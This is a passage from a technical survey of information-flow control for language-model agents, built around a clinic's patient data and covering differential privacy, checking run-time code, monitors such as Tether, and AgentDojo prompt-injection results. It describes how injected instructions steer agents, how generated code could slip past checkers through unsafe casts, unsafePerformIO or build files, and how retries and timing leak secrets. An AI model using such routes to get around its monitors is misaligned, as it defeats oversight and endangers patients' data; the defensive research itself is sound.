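Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ were both zero, the record would have no effect on the distribution of trained models, which is noninterference for that record. Useful training needs a positive ε, so the definition permits a small, measured amount of interference. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including a patient's record makes any given outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. The bound also covers everything anyone later computes from the weights, including the model's replies, so unlike an average score, it holds whatever questions an attacker asks.

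Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each training example can change the weights in one step, then adding random noise. *VaultGemma* describes the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start, as of its release. Tests detected no exact or approximate memorisation of its training text. The model was less capable than models trained without the protection.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one record, which is one sequence, or chunk of training text. A patient whose details appear in ten sequences gets a weaker bound, because the factors for each sequence multiply. If ε = 1 for each sequence, and ignoring δ, the factor for all ten is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. To protect patients, a clinic would have to define a record as everything about one patient.

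VaultGemma's formal guarantee covers only its original training text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes VaultGemma in its experiments to examine how a privately trained model responds to sensitive data in later training. If the clinic continued training the model on patient notes without differential privacy, the guarantee would not cover those notes. Differential privacy also does not limit what a model repeats from its prompt, so a system that uses a privately trained model still needs labels on the context.

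Differential privacy covers only part of the patients' policy. It could limit what a model reveals about any one child, but the patients asked the clinic not to use minors' records at all. It also allows a model to learn facts about a group, such as a high rate of diabetes on the coast, even if the group has fewer than 20 members.

The clinic could also leave a general model's weights unchanged and train a separate module, a small set of additional weights, on its own records. It would label the module {identity, diagnosis} and load it only for people allowed to see such data. A reply's label would then be the join of the labels on its context and on every loaded module. When the module is not loaded, the reply cannot depend on the records through the weights, as long as nobody used the records to train or select anything in the shared model.

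Even with this separation, people who are allowed to use the module might extract individual records from it. The clinic could limit this risk by training the module with differential privacy. Keeping the records in one module also makes deletion easier, because if a patient withdrew consent, the clinic could discard the module and train a new one without that patient's data, leaving the general model unchanged.

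## Whether code generated at run time can be checked

A static analyser needs code to analyse, and the clinic's agent has none until the model writes some. How serious this is depends on what the analyser can see before the code runs:

| Situation | Example from the clinic | What a checker can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | The agent writes all five lines, then submits them | Everything, before anything runs |
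| Program in pieces | The agent reads the partner's email, then writes code to suit it | Each piece as it arrives, but none of the later ones |
| Hidden code | The agent calls a service on another company's server, or runs a compiled program | The call, and sometimes its effects on files and the network |

### Eval and reflection

Programs were generating code long before language models did. Python and JavaScript both have a function called `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code:

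```
action = "send_" + "email(partner, rows)"
eval(action)
```

An analyser that looks for calls to `send_email` finds none here. It could work out this string, but not one that arrives from a web page during the run. Reflection, which lets a program look up functions and fields by name while it runs, causes the same problem. The line `getattr(mail, name)(partner, rows)` calls whichever function `name` refers to at that moment.

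An analyser can ignore lines that run text as code, as many bug-finding tools do, and miss any leak inside them. Or it can assume that the text might send any data anywhere, and reject almost every program that uses `eval`. Neither approach was much use for web pages, where scripts from advertising and statistics companies often run on the same page as a login form.

`eval` can also change what the code around it means. *Information-Flow Security for a Core of JavaScript* (Hedin and Sabelfeld, 2012) gives the example of a function that uses `eval` to declare a local variable only if a secret is true, and then sets the variable of that name to zero. If the secret is true, the zero stays inside the function. Otherwise it goes into a global variable that other scripts can read. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) lists code built at run time and changes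 to where JavaScript looks up names as reasons why static analysis of the language is difficult.

Hedin and Sabelfeld therefore tracked labels during execution. When a monitor reaches the text given to `eval`, it can handle that text as ordinary code. Their other main reason was that two JavaScript variables can refer to the same object. This is hard to track with static analysis, but a monitor can store the label in the object itself. They proved noninterference for a core of JavaScript that includes `eval`.

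The price is that a monitor sees only the branch that runs. Suppose it raises a variable's label whenever the program writes to the variable under a secret condition:

```
greet = True
skip = False
if p.diagnosis == "diabetes":
    skip = True
if not skip:
    greet = False
if greet:
    send_email(partner, "Good morning")
```

If the patient has diabetes, `skip` becomes true and secret, the program does not run `greet = False`, and `greet` keeps its public label. If not, `skip` stays public and `greet` becomes false. The email therefore goes out only for patients with diabetes, but its condition is labeled public. Hedin and Sabelfeld prevent this leak by forbidding a program to raise a label under a secret condition, so the program stops at `skip = True`. A programmer can avoid the stop by marking `skip` as secret before the branch. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL had this leak more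 than a decade later.

Other researchers kept more of the analysis static. *Information Flow Analysis for a Dynamically Typed Functional Language with Staged Metaprogramming* (2013) proves that a fully static analysis is sound for a language whose programs build new code from code fragments instead of text. It leaves translating ordinary `eval` into that form to future work. According to *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019), Chugh and colleagues combined static and run-time analysis to report flows to sensitive places, such as the browser's address bar, from code passed to `eval`.

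### Checking each piece as it arrives

An agent's code is easier to check than a web page's because the harness receives the complete program from the model and can analyse it before running any of it. As long as the program contains no `eval` of its own, this is ordinary static analysis. Checking code just before it runs seemed too slow for browsers, but Odersky and colleagues report that the Scala compiler checks a typical agent program in under a second, far less time than the model takes to write it.

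Code that arrives in pieces needs more care. Suppose the agent submits these two programs one after the other:

```
# piece 1
first = read_table("patients")[0].diagnosis

# piece 2
send_email(partner, first)
```

A checker that analyzes each piece separately might accept both, because piece 1 sends nothing and piece 2 doesn't mention the table. The checker has to keep the label on `first` between pieces. It also has to account for what the model has read. If the model has read the diagnosis, its choice of whether to write `send_email(partner, "Good morning")` as the next piece can reveal the diagnosis.

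One rule covers both dangers. Let Γₙ be the record of every stored variable's label after piece *n*, and let pcₙ be the join of the labels on everything the model had read when it wrote that piece. The check for piece *n* is then

Γₙ₋₁, pcₙ ⊢ pieceₙ ⇒ Γₙ

The piece must pass a check that starts with the old labels and the program-counter label at pcₙ, and that produces the new labels. A session in which every piece passes is equivalent to one long program in which each piece sits inside a conditional on what the model has read. A proof that covers such programs therefore also covers the session, even though nobody knew the later pieces at the start.

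GAAP and LLMbda both apply the label of what the model has read to the code it writes next. TACIT keeps classified data away from the main model, so the data can't affect what code that model writes. TACIT can also keep a session open between programs, and the compiler checks each new program against the types of everything the earlier programs defined. Labels have to last from one piece of code to the next, but permissions should expire, as TACIT's do when the block that requested them ends.

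The loop that re-prompts the model after a failure also needs checking. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's monitor runs inside an ordinary, untracked Python retry loop. Whether the monitor blocks a program can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can trigger retries learns one bit from each attempt and can eventually recover the whole secret. Retrying after a compiler error is safer because the compiler never reads the patient table, so its error messages can't depend on a diagnosis.

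### What a safe language has to leave out

All of this assumes that generated code can't get around the checker. Most general-purpose languages have features that let it, usually because experienced programmers sometimes need them. This Scala program uses a type cast to pass off a function that sends email as a pure one:

```scala
val send = (rows: List[Patient]) => sendEmail(partner, rows.toString)
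readPatients().map(send.asInstanceOf[List[Patient] -> Unit])
```

The compiler would normally reject `send` here because its type includes the network capability. The cast tells the compiler to forget that. TACIT's safe mode closes this gap and several others:

| Rule in safe mode | What agent code could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| No unchecked casts or pattern matches | Present a function that uses the network as pure |
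| Nothing from the `caps.unsafe` module | Make the compiler stop tracking a capability |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | Turn off a check that would have failed |
| No run-time reflection | Open a `Classified` wrapper by looking up its hidden field |
| Capture checking and explicit nulls always on, with changes to variables tracked | Copy a diagnosis from a supposedly pure function into a variable outside it |
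| Global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves | Call a library function that prints or sends data without a capability |

The last rule excludes even Scala's standard print functions, which TACIT replaces with its own.

ELBA can get similar protection from Safe Haskell, a restricted form of Haskell that programmers select with a compiler flag. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives `unsafePerformIO` as an example of what it excludes. That function runs an action inside an expression whose type promises no actions:

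```haskell
cases :: Int
cases = unsafePerformIO (emailTable partner >> return 41)
```

`cases` has the type of a whole number, but computing it emails the table. If agents could write code like this, ELBA's check on the expected type would be useless. Safe Haskell also rules out `unsafeCoerce`, which treats a value of one type as another, and Template Haskell, which runs code during compilation and can access the internals of abstract types. An agent with either could forge the `Report` that the clinic's library is supposed to control.

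Libraries sometimes need unsafe features for harmless purposes, such as storing a function's earlier results in a hidden table to save time. Scala's developers can mark such a module `@assumeSafe`, and safe mode then accepts it without checking inside. Whoever adds the mark is responsible for proving that the hidden table holds only earlier results, so each mark adds to the trusted base.

Stanley and colleagues avoided the problem by designing a language too small to have such features. They considered writing GAAP's plans in Python, but found existing trackers for it incomplete or unsound because the language is so complex. GAAP's plans contain only tool calls and comparisons, and the tools do everything else.

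### Tools whose code nobody can examine

Most agents eventually call something the checker can't read, such as a service on another company's server, a compiled program or a shell command. *IFC Inside* (Heule, Stefan and colleagues, 2015) provides a theory that applies to some of these. It gives each component a single label and controls what crosses the component's boundary without inspecting its internals, so it works for any language whose outside effects the system can control. As with a language model, the safe assumption is that all of a component's output depends on all of its input.

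The harness can enforce that boundary for a program on the clinic's own computer, but not for a remote service, which may pass data on without the clinic knowing. A checker can only treat the service as a recipient and decide what data it may receive.

More precise checks of code generated at run time rely on weaker safeguards, such as annotations and allowlists. Annotations, such as GAAP's, are only as reliable as the person who wrote them. Allowlists specify which commands may run, but not what those commands do.

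Sandboxes limit which files and servers a program can reach. Odersky and colleagues point out that sandboxes, like access control, don't stop a leak between two permitted operations, such as reading the patient table and contacting the mail server.

### Finding out what a tool does

What many tools do is unknown only because nobody has examined their code. Agents usually choose a tool by its description, which may be outdated or incomplete. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing text to a file, whose code also sends the length of the text to a statistics service.

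In this system, the tool's developer runs a static analysis built on Paralegal, which produces a summary called a synopsis. For the file-writing tool, the synopsis shows that the path and the text can both affect what the tool writes to disk, and that the text can also affect what it sends over the network. The network entry reveals that the tool sends the statistics report. A policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy for the current task, and can block the tool if the text is confidential.

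The synopsis can't specify which file the tool will write to, because that depends on the `path` the tool receives at run time. With static analysis alone, the engine would have to reject the tool under a policy that permits writing in only one folder. The system therefore requires developers to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that takes its limits from the user's side with every call. Developers might forget a sandbox or change its limits, so a further static analysis checks that they haven't.

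Adam and colleagues tested this by replaying three recorded sessions with a real set of programming tools. Each session had a version that did what the user intended and one that went wrong, for example by publishing a settings file containing a secret key.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Faulty versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
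| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis combined with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six sessions can show that the combination works, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The prototype also assumes that something else supplies the right policy for each request, including which files contain secrets. It handles only tools written in Rust, but many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyse soundly. For tools on a remote server, the user would also need remote attestation, a hardware-backed proof that the server is running the code the developer analysed.

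From a synopsis, the clinic could learn whether a reporting tool sends its input over the network, but not whether the tool sends counts of at least 20 patients or the patients' names. The static analysis stops where a tool runs a shell command or queries a database, and it has to rely on conservative assumptions about what follows.

### Tether and the effects of a command

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) consider it too hard to predict a shell command's effects from its text, and too dangerous to run the command directly to find out. Tether runs it in a temporary copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a local proxy. If the policy permits everything the command tried to do, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

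To find out what the command did, Tether records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact a server. It translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A policy monitor then updates a label σ for each file, and a label T for everything the agent's model has seen. Leaving out some details about folders, three of the rules are:

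- read(f): T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
- write(f): σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T
- copy(f, g): σ(g) becomes σ(f)

An upload of file *f* to an outside server passes if T ⊔ σ(f) ⊑ Public. Here is how that works when the clinic's agent runs three commands:

| Command | Inferred action | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `curl --json @report.txt "$PARTNER"` | Upload `report.txt` | Public | allow |
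| `cp patients.csv report.txt` | Copy `patients.csv` to `report.txt` | Sensitive | allow |
| `curl --json @report.txt "$PARTNER"` | Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | deny |

The first and last commands are identical, so a list of permitted commands would have to allow both or block both. Copying leaves T unchanged because the file's contents never reach the model. If the agent printed the table instead, T would become Sensitive and the monitor would block later uploads, even of public files.

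System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it used them. If a script reads `patients.csv` and then sends something to the partner, Tether treats this as uploading the table, so it would block the clinic's five-line program even though the program sends only permitted counts. Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add declassification, but left it out because their policy didn't need it. Even with declassification, somebody would have to approve the counting program separately, because its system calls look the same as those of a program that sends names.

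The monitor and its policy language are written in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches the model if the model starts without any. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. The proofs concern abstract actions, so they hold for real commands only if Tether translates the system calls correctly. The researchers tested this translation by carrying out the same file operations in many ways, and by having an AI agent attack the system. Early versions missed some flows, including ones through hard links, which give one file two names. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

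They then replayed recorded sessions from two collections of realistic software tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature that has a language model review each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When the researchers gave Auto Mode their policy, its false alarms fell to 3.5%, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line doesn't show what a script will do.

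Tether's perfect score might not hold against new attacks, because the researchers refined the shared policy by running it on sessions from the same benchmarks. The score also excludes sessions that used databases or background programs, which Tether can't yet follow and can only block. That would be a serious restriction if the clinic kept its patient table in a database. Sistla and colleagues also judged that no formal monitor could handle 28.2% of the sessions in one collection and 22.1% in the other. In these, the agent might make a malicious change to a file it has permission to edit, and only someone who understood the change could recognize the problem.

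### Coding agents with a shell

Agents that write software are the hardest to check because a shell combines all these difficulties. An agent can write a program in any language, compile it, and run it with a command that doesn't show what the program contains. It works in small steps and keeps intermediate results in files, where a checker for a single language loses track of their labels. Even an ordinary command such as `grep -r` may open every file on the machine, including secret files the search doesn't need. Tether then has to assume that the agent has read them, and such overtainting caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

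GAAP's and TACIT's designers acknowledge much of this. Stanley and colleagues limit GAAP to personal assistants that call tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and say that coding agents' improvised shell scripts are harder to analyse. Odersky and colleagues say that external commands escape TACIT's safe mode, so the guarantee is then no stronger than the list of permitted commands. They advise permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

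Even a short list of safe commands can permit a great deal. One of their examples of a safe command is `sbt`, Scala's build tool, which runs code from the project's own build files. An agent that can edit those files can use `sbt` to run any code it puts in them.

The clinic's reporting agent doesn't need a shell, so the clinic can give it a few typed functions and turn everything else off. An agent that maintains the clinic's software does need a shell, but it can usually work with an invented patient table, so the real table never has to be on the same machine.

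## Leaks that remain when the check passes

### The branch not taken

The "Good morning" email in the previous section slipped past a monitor because the program skipped a write, so one variable never received a secret label. The same leak needs only a secret `x` and two public variables:

```
y = True
z = True
if x: y = False
if y: z = False
```

At the end, `z` always equals `x`. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, use this program to test a simple monitor, which marks a variable as secret whenever the program writes to it under a secret condition:

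| Secret `x` | `y` after the first conditional | `z` at the end |
|---|---|---|
| True | False, secret | True, public |
| False | True, public | False, public |

When `x` is false, `y` keeps its public label although its value depends on the secret, so `z` is a public copy of `x` in both runs.

Fenton's early machine did not have this problem because its labels could be fixed. If `y` is permanently public, the machine does not set it to false under a secret condition, so `y` stays true whatever `x` is. Denning reports Fenton's proof that, with fixed labels, a monitor can safely ignore the branches that do not run. Sabelfeld and Russo's *From dynamic to static and back* later showed, for a simple language, that a purely run-time monitor can give the same assurance as Denning-style static analysis. The leak appears when labels can change during a run, as they do in CaMeL.

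A static checker catches the leak because it analyzes `y = False` whether or not a run reaches that line. If labels are fixed, it rejects the line. If labels can change, it always marks `y` as secret after the first conditional and `z` as secret after the second, so it rejects any attempt to send `z` to the partner.

Monitors can avoid the leak by stopping the program at the write to `y`, as Hedin and Sabelfeld's monitor does. This rule, called no-sensitive-upgrade, also halts harmless programs. If the next line set `y` back to true, nothing would leak, but the monitor would already have stopped the run.

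Austin and Flanagan's alternative gives `y` a third label, meaning that the value is secret in this run but may have a public label in another. The program can continue and can safely overwrite `y`, but it halts if it branches on `y` while that label remains. A programmer can prevent the halt by marking `y` as secret just before the branch, which makes it secret in every run. Austin and Flanagan suggest finding these places automatically during a trial period, when the monitor adds the marks but does not yet guarantee anything.

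A hybrid monitor analyses the branch that did not run and labels everything that branch might have changed. Assaf and Naumann (2016), in *Calculational Design of Information Flow Monitors (extended version)*, note that such techniques have had limited practical impact, partly because tracking alternative paths is slow. Faster, less precise versions can raise too many false alarms.

Some such compromise is unavoidable. Russo and Sabelfeld proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that no sound monitor that examines only the code it runs can accept every program that a standard static analysis with changeable labels accepts. Their result also led them to find an error in a previously published system.

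The harness can read both branches if the clinic's agent submits a whole program. But when the agent chooses one step at a time, there is no second branch to read, because nobody knows what the model would have done with different data. The harness has to use the label of everything the model has read instead.

### One bit per run

Stopping a program early can reveal a secret. No-sensitive-upgrade stops the program above exactly when `x` is true, so someone waiting for its output learns `x` from whether the output appears.

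Most information-flow theorems allow this because they are termination-insensitive, meaning that they compare only runs that finish. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* explicitly includes halts by the monitor in the leak that its theorem tolerates. If a program produces output only at the end, an observer can distinguish only between finishing and not finishing, so one run leaks at most one bit.

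The limit is higher if the program produces output as it runs. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues) gives the example of a program that counts upwards, publishes each number, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret. The last number published is the secret. The typing rules described earlier accept this program because the loop that depends on the secret writes nothing. Established tools such as Jif and Flow Caml accept it too. The program would leak just as much if it crashed instead of looping.

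Askarov and colleagues proved that an attacker watching one run can do no better than this kind of brute-force search, whose length grows exponentially with the number of bits in the secret. This limit protects a random 128-bit key well, since the key has about 10³⁸ possible values, but it does little to protect a diagnosis. If the clinic uses 1,000 diagnosis codes, a program could try all of them in 1,000 outputs.

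The one-bit limit also holds only if nobody can run the program again. Birgisson and Sabelfeld's *Multi-run security* considers a medical database that outside analysts query through a web page. If whether a run finishes depends on both the secret data and the analyst's input, each new input can reveal something different about the same secret. In a quick experiment, a program that Jif had certified leaked about one bit per second, fast enough to reveal a credit card number within a minute. CaMeL's untracked retry loop, which Garby and colleagues criticised, has the same weakness.

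The strictest remedy is to forbid secrets from affecting whether a program finishes. In practice, this usually means banning loops that depend on secret data, which would rule out a lot of useful code. Birgisson and Sabelfeld propose a narrower rule, under which secret data and attacker-controlled data may each affect whether a program finishes, but a mixture of the two may not. Rerunning the program then reveals nothing new about the secret, so the total leak through termination stays at one bit. The rule needs integrity labels, which mark the inputs an attacker can choose, as well as confidentiality labels.

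The clinic could also cap the number of attempts. Five runs that each leak one bit can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. A cap of five would protect a long password fairly well, but five bits might be enough to pick out one diagnosis from a short list.

How much a leak through termination matters depends on who wrote the code. Bay and Askarov's *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* describes a choice between strong guarantees for untrusted code and weaker, more permissive ones for code that is unlikely to exploit termination. It points out that neither option suits systems that mix the two kinds of code. An agent is such a system, because the same model may write an honest program for one task and follow an injected instruction during another.

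*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) argues for restricting who can influence the timing and content of a release. An application might then tolerate the small leak caused by a poor signal, but forbid a halt that a malicious party can influence.

### Timing and other channels

A program that always finishes can still leak information through its running time. Suppose the clinic's program sends a local model a follow-up question about each patient with diabetes, and each answer takes two seconds. The coast has 12 cases, too few for the report, so the program leaves that region out. But those cases still delay the email by 24 seconds. A partner who knows how the program works and how long the rest of it takes could calculate the missing count.

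The theory has excluded covert channels from the start. Denning set them aside, giving the example of a process's effect on system load, and Denning and Denning left them to run-time controls. Assaf and Naumann note that proofs for monitors use an idealised account of execution that ignores timing.

Costa and colleagues assume that attackers cannot directly observe the queries FIDES sends to its model or the replies. If the model runs on another company's servers, someone watching the network may see when messages are sent and roughly how long they are, even if the connection is encrypted. These details can depend on a patient's record, and no label on the reply covers them.

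*Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* cites published attacks of this kind that work, and predicts that these channels will become more attractive to attackers as defences close the ordinary ones. For now, an agent that emails the wrong column is probably a greater risk to the clinic. The clinic can easily remove most of the timing leak by holding every report until a fixed hour. The partner could then learn only whether the program had finished by that time.

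### Permitted counts that add up

Some leaks use only releases that the policy allows. Suppose the research partner knows that the clinic has exactly one patient over 90 in the north. It asks for two counts:

| Request | Count |
|---|---|
| Adults with diabetes in the north | 41 |
| Adults with diabetes in the north, aged 90 or under | 40 |

Both counts exclude minors and cover at least 20 people, so both programs pass. But 41 − 40 = 1, so the partner learns that the patient over 90 has diabetes. If the second count had also been 41, the partner would have learned that the patient does not have it.

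Each program revealed only what the policy permitted, so the flow checks were correct. The flaw is in the policy, which permits each count separately. Birgisson and Sabelfeld describe an attacker's knowledge after one run as the set of secrets consistent with its output, and after several runs as the intersection of those sets. Many possible tables give a count of 41, and many give 40 for the younger group, but the oldest patient has diabetes in every table that gives both.

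They therefore state a policy as a limit on what all the runs together may reveal. The policy divides the possible secrets into classes, and no series of runs may let an attacker distinguish two secrets in the same class. The clinic would have to decide in advance on the full set of statistics that the partner may ever receive. The `countCases` function in the Haskell example comes close to this because it accepts a disease but no age limit, so an agent that can use only this function cannot ask the second question.

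The partner can still learn about an individual by comparing counts released at different times. If the clinic reports 41 cases in March and 42 in April, and the partner knows that only one patient joined in between, the partner learns the new patient's diagnosis. The clinic would need a log of past releases to detect this. Alternatively, it could add noise to the counts under differential privacy, which limits what repeated releases reveal.

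Programs can also misuse a permitted release by changing the data first, as the agent did when it replaced regions with patients' names before calling `releaseCounts`. Birgisson and Sabelfeld's type system rejects a program that modifies a variable before releasing something computed from it. This would stop the agent's substitution, but not the pair of counts computed from unmodified data.

### Measuring leakage in bits

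Since useful programs release something, researchers have tried to measure how much. Quantitative information flow compares an attacker's uncertainty before and after seeing the output. Birgisson and Sabelfeld use a measure from Smith. Let V be the probability that the attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try:

leakage = log₂(1 / V before) − log₂(1 / V after)

Suppose a program divides a secret number from 0 to 255 by 4 and publishes the remainder. Before seeing the remainder, an attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the number. Afterwards, 64 candidates remain, so the chance is 1 in 64. The leakage is log₂ 256 − log₂ 64 = 8 − 6 = 2 bits. For any deterministic program whose possible secrets are equally likely, the leakage is log₂ of the number of different possible outputs, here log₂ 4 = 2.

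Suppose there are 100 adults in the north and every possible column of yes-or-no diagnoses is equally likely. The report can contain any count from 20 to 100, or no count, so it has 82 possible outputs and leaks log₂ 82, or about 6.4, of the column's 100 bits. Once the partner has received a count of 41, the follow-up count that leaves out the oldest patient can only be 40 or 41, so it leaks only one more bit, but that bit is the patient's diagnosis.

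A low total of leaked bits therefore doesn't guarantee that each patient is safe. Birgisson and Sabelfeld acknowledge a similar limit in their one-bit guarantee, since one yes-or-no answer can reveal the whole secret if only one value fits it. Bit counts are more useful for comparing designs or limiting retries than for deciding whether a particular leak is harmless. The calculation also assumes that all secrets are equally likely, but some diagnoses are more common than others.

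### What endorsement lets in

Endorsing untrusted data causes a similar problem for integrity. Suppose a quarantined model reads the partner's email and picks one of four reports from a fixed list, and the program endorses its choice. Someone who forges the email then has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence.

In LLMbda, a function that enforces such a list has to endorse a copy of the value before checking it, and release the copy only if it is on the list. If the function checked first, it would branch on untrusted data, which would make the program-counter label untrusted, and the endorsement inside the branch would have no effect. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved the limit of log₂ *n* bits for a list of *n* values.

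LLMbda also confines each endorsement to one dimension of the label. Write a label as ⟨i, s⟩, where *i* is its integrity and *s* its confidentiality. Endorsing a value to a new integrity level *i′* changes its label as follows:

⟨i, s⟩  becomes  pc ⊔ ⟨i′, s⟩

Endorsement never lowers the confidentiality part, *s*. If a program endorses a free-text diagnosis labeled ⟨untrusted, secret⟩, the result is at best ⟨trusted, secret⟩, so the program still can't send it to the partner. Endorsement therefore cannot weaken LLMbda's confidentiality theorem.

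The program-counter label (pc) further limits endorsement. Code that a model wrote after reading untrusted text runs with an untrusted pc, so any endorsement in it has no effect. But this protection disappears if an earlier step endorsed the text, because the generated code then runs as trusted and its own endorsements take full effect. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a marked value again. They have built this safeguard but have not yet precisely defined what it guarantees.

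A short list doesn't help either when the agent needs an open-ended value, such as an account number or an email address. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, the only successful attacks on their agent exploited a task of this kind. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Refusing to endorse the file would have blocked the attack but made the task impossible. Similarly, if a clinic tells its agent to send the counts to "the address in this letter," whoever wrote the letter chooses the recipient.

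### Wrong labels, wrong annotations and routine approvals

A theorem about labels assumes the labels are correct. Garby and colleagues make the developer of LLMbda's tool library responsible for labelling every source and checking every sink. Values without a label count as public and trusted, as they do in Microsoft's Agent Framework. An agent could therefore email an unlabelled column of doctors' notes without breaking any rule in the proof.

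The tracker itself can also lose labels. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into text in CaMeL made the value trusted. A machine-checked proof rules out this kind of bug in LLMbda's interpreter. But the proof treats data sources as part of the program, so it can't establish that the label on a real mailbox or database is correct.

Annotations carry the same risk. If GAAP's annotation for an email tool listed the `to` field but omitted `cc`, GAAP would never ask about the people copied in.

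Many systems ask a person when a check fails, which works only if the person reads the question. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue and of attackers who talk users into approving, and Odersky and colleagues say that people tend to ignore confirmations in practice. Neither paper gives figures, so it is unclear how often agent users approve requests by habit. The number of requests alone is a concern. Even at GAAP's lower rate of 1.5 questions per task, a clinic that gave its agent 40 tasks a day would face 60 questions a day.

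Careful readers can also approve a request they should refuse if the question omits relevant information. A staff member who sees "Send the partner the count 40?" has no reason to refuse. But if the partner received a count of 41 last week, the two counts together could reveal more than either does alone. An approval screen should therefore show what the recipient has already received.

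## What tests on agents show about security and lost utility

Tests provide evidence about how often the clinic's agent will finish a report, and about whether the software the clinic installs contains a mistake that the proof's idealised model lacks. The theorems in the previous sections cover every program in their scope, but they don't settle either question.

### How AgentDojo works

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates four settings for an assistant: an office, a travel service, a bank and the workplace chat program Slack. Its 97 user tasks include summarising recent bank transactions and making a payment described in a file.

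Each setting also has injection tasks, which are possible attacker goals such as stealing money. AgentDojo plants instructions for carrying out these tasks in data the agent is likely to read, and pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank setting has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which gives 144 pairs. The planted text comes in several formats, including a plain note that begins "TODO:". A stronger format, called Tool Knowledge, spells out which tools to call and assumes the attacker knows what tools the agent has.

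After each run, short programs check what the agent did. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completed, and researchers measure it with and without attacks. The attack success rate is the share of pairs, each combining a user task with an attack, in which the attacker achieved their goal.

These automatic checks sometimes misclassify a run. In one travel task, the user asks the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker plants a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. Odersky and colleagues report that their agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. It can also count an attack as successful when a monitor blocked the harmful action the agent tried.

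AgentDojo was not designed for information-flow systems, so it has no labels or policies, and each research team has to add its own. The FIDES paper, for example, marks a field as untrusted if any injection task targets it. This tests enforcement cleanly, but it requires knowing exactly where attacks will come from, which the clinic would not know.

### Attacks that got through

FIDES's developers tested it on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and the Tool Knowledge attack. After they corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand, the results showed that 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without defences. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced that to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero.

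CaMeL's published results for two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, include one successful attack in 1,926 attempts. TACIT, tested on the same models and tasks, also had one successful attack, the misjudged hotel booking.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, their LLMbda agent, on the banking tasks with three models and three repetitions, in 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and both on the task described earlier, in which the agent pays whatever a file specifies. The one successful attack on CaMeL was of the same kind. The user had let the file decide where the money went, so these cases don't reveal a flaw in the flow tracking.

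Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call. An agent that writes its plan before reading untrusted data resists these attacks without any labels. The other 47 pairs, which account for 423 of the 1,296 runs, are the real test of enforcement. For a model that resisted all 141 of its runs on these pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its resistance rate still extends down to 92.4%, because the runs repeat the same 47 pairs.

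Tests of CaMeL exposed a weakness in its design. One task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policy checks turned off, the planning model twice wrote a program that read instructions from the file and had a branch for every tool. The file's author could then choose which tools the agent used, even though the planning model had never read the file. CaMeL's policy checks blocked this attack when they were on, but separating the planning model from the model that reads untrusted data did not prevent it.

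AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer separate good defences from bad ones when agents use newer models. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports tests of ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. Every model resisted every attack in both systems, even with the policies turned off. Newer models can still be vulnerable to other attacks. The same paper notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

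ELBA's developers therefore simulated an attack that always works. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing a planted instruction, they replaced its whole prompt with that data, so that it received the attacker's instructions as its task. They ran all 105 Slack pairs seven times with each model:

| ELBA's policies | Attacks resisted, of 735 per model | User tasks completed, of 735 per model |
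|---|---|---|
| Off | 425–621 | 494–558 |
| On | 735 | 294–351 |

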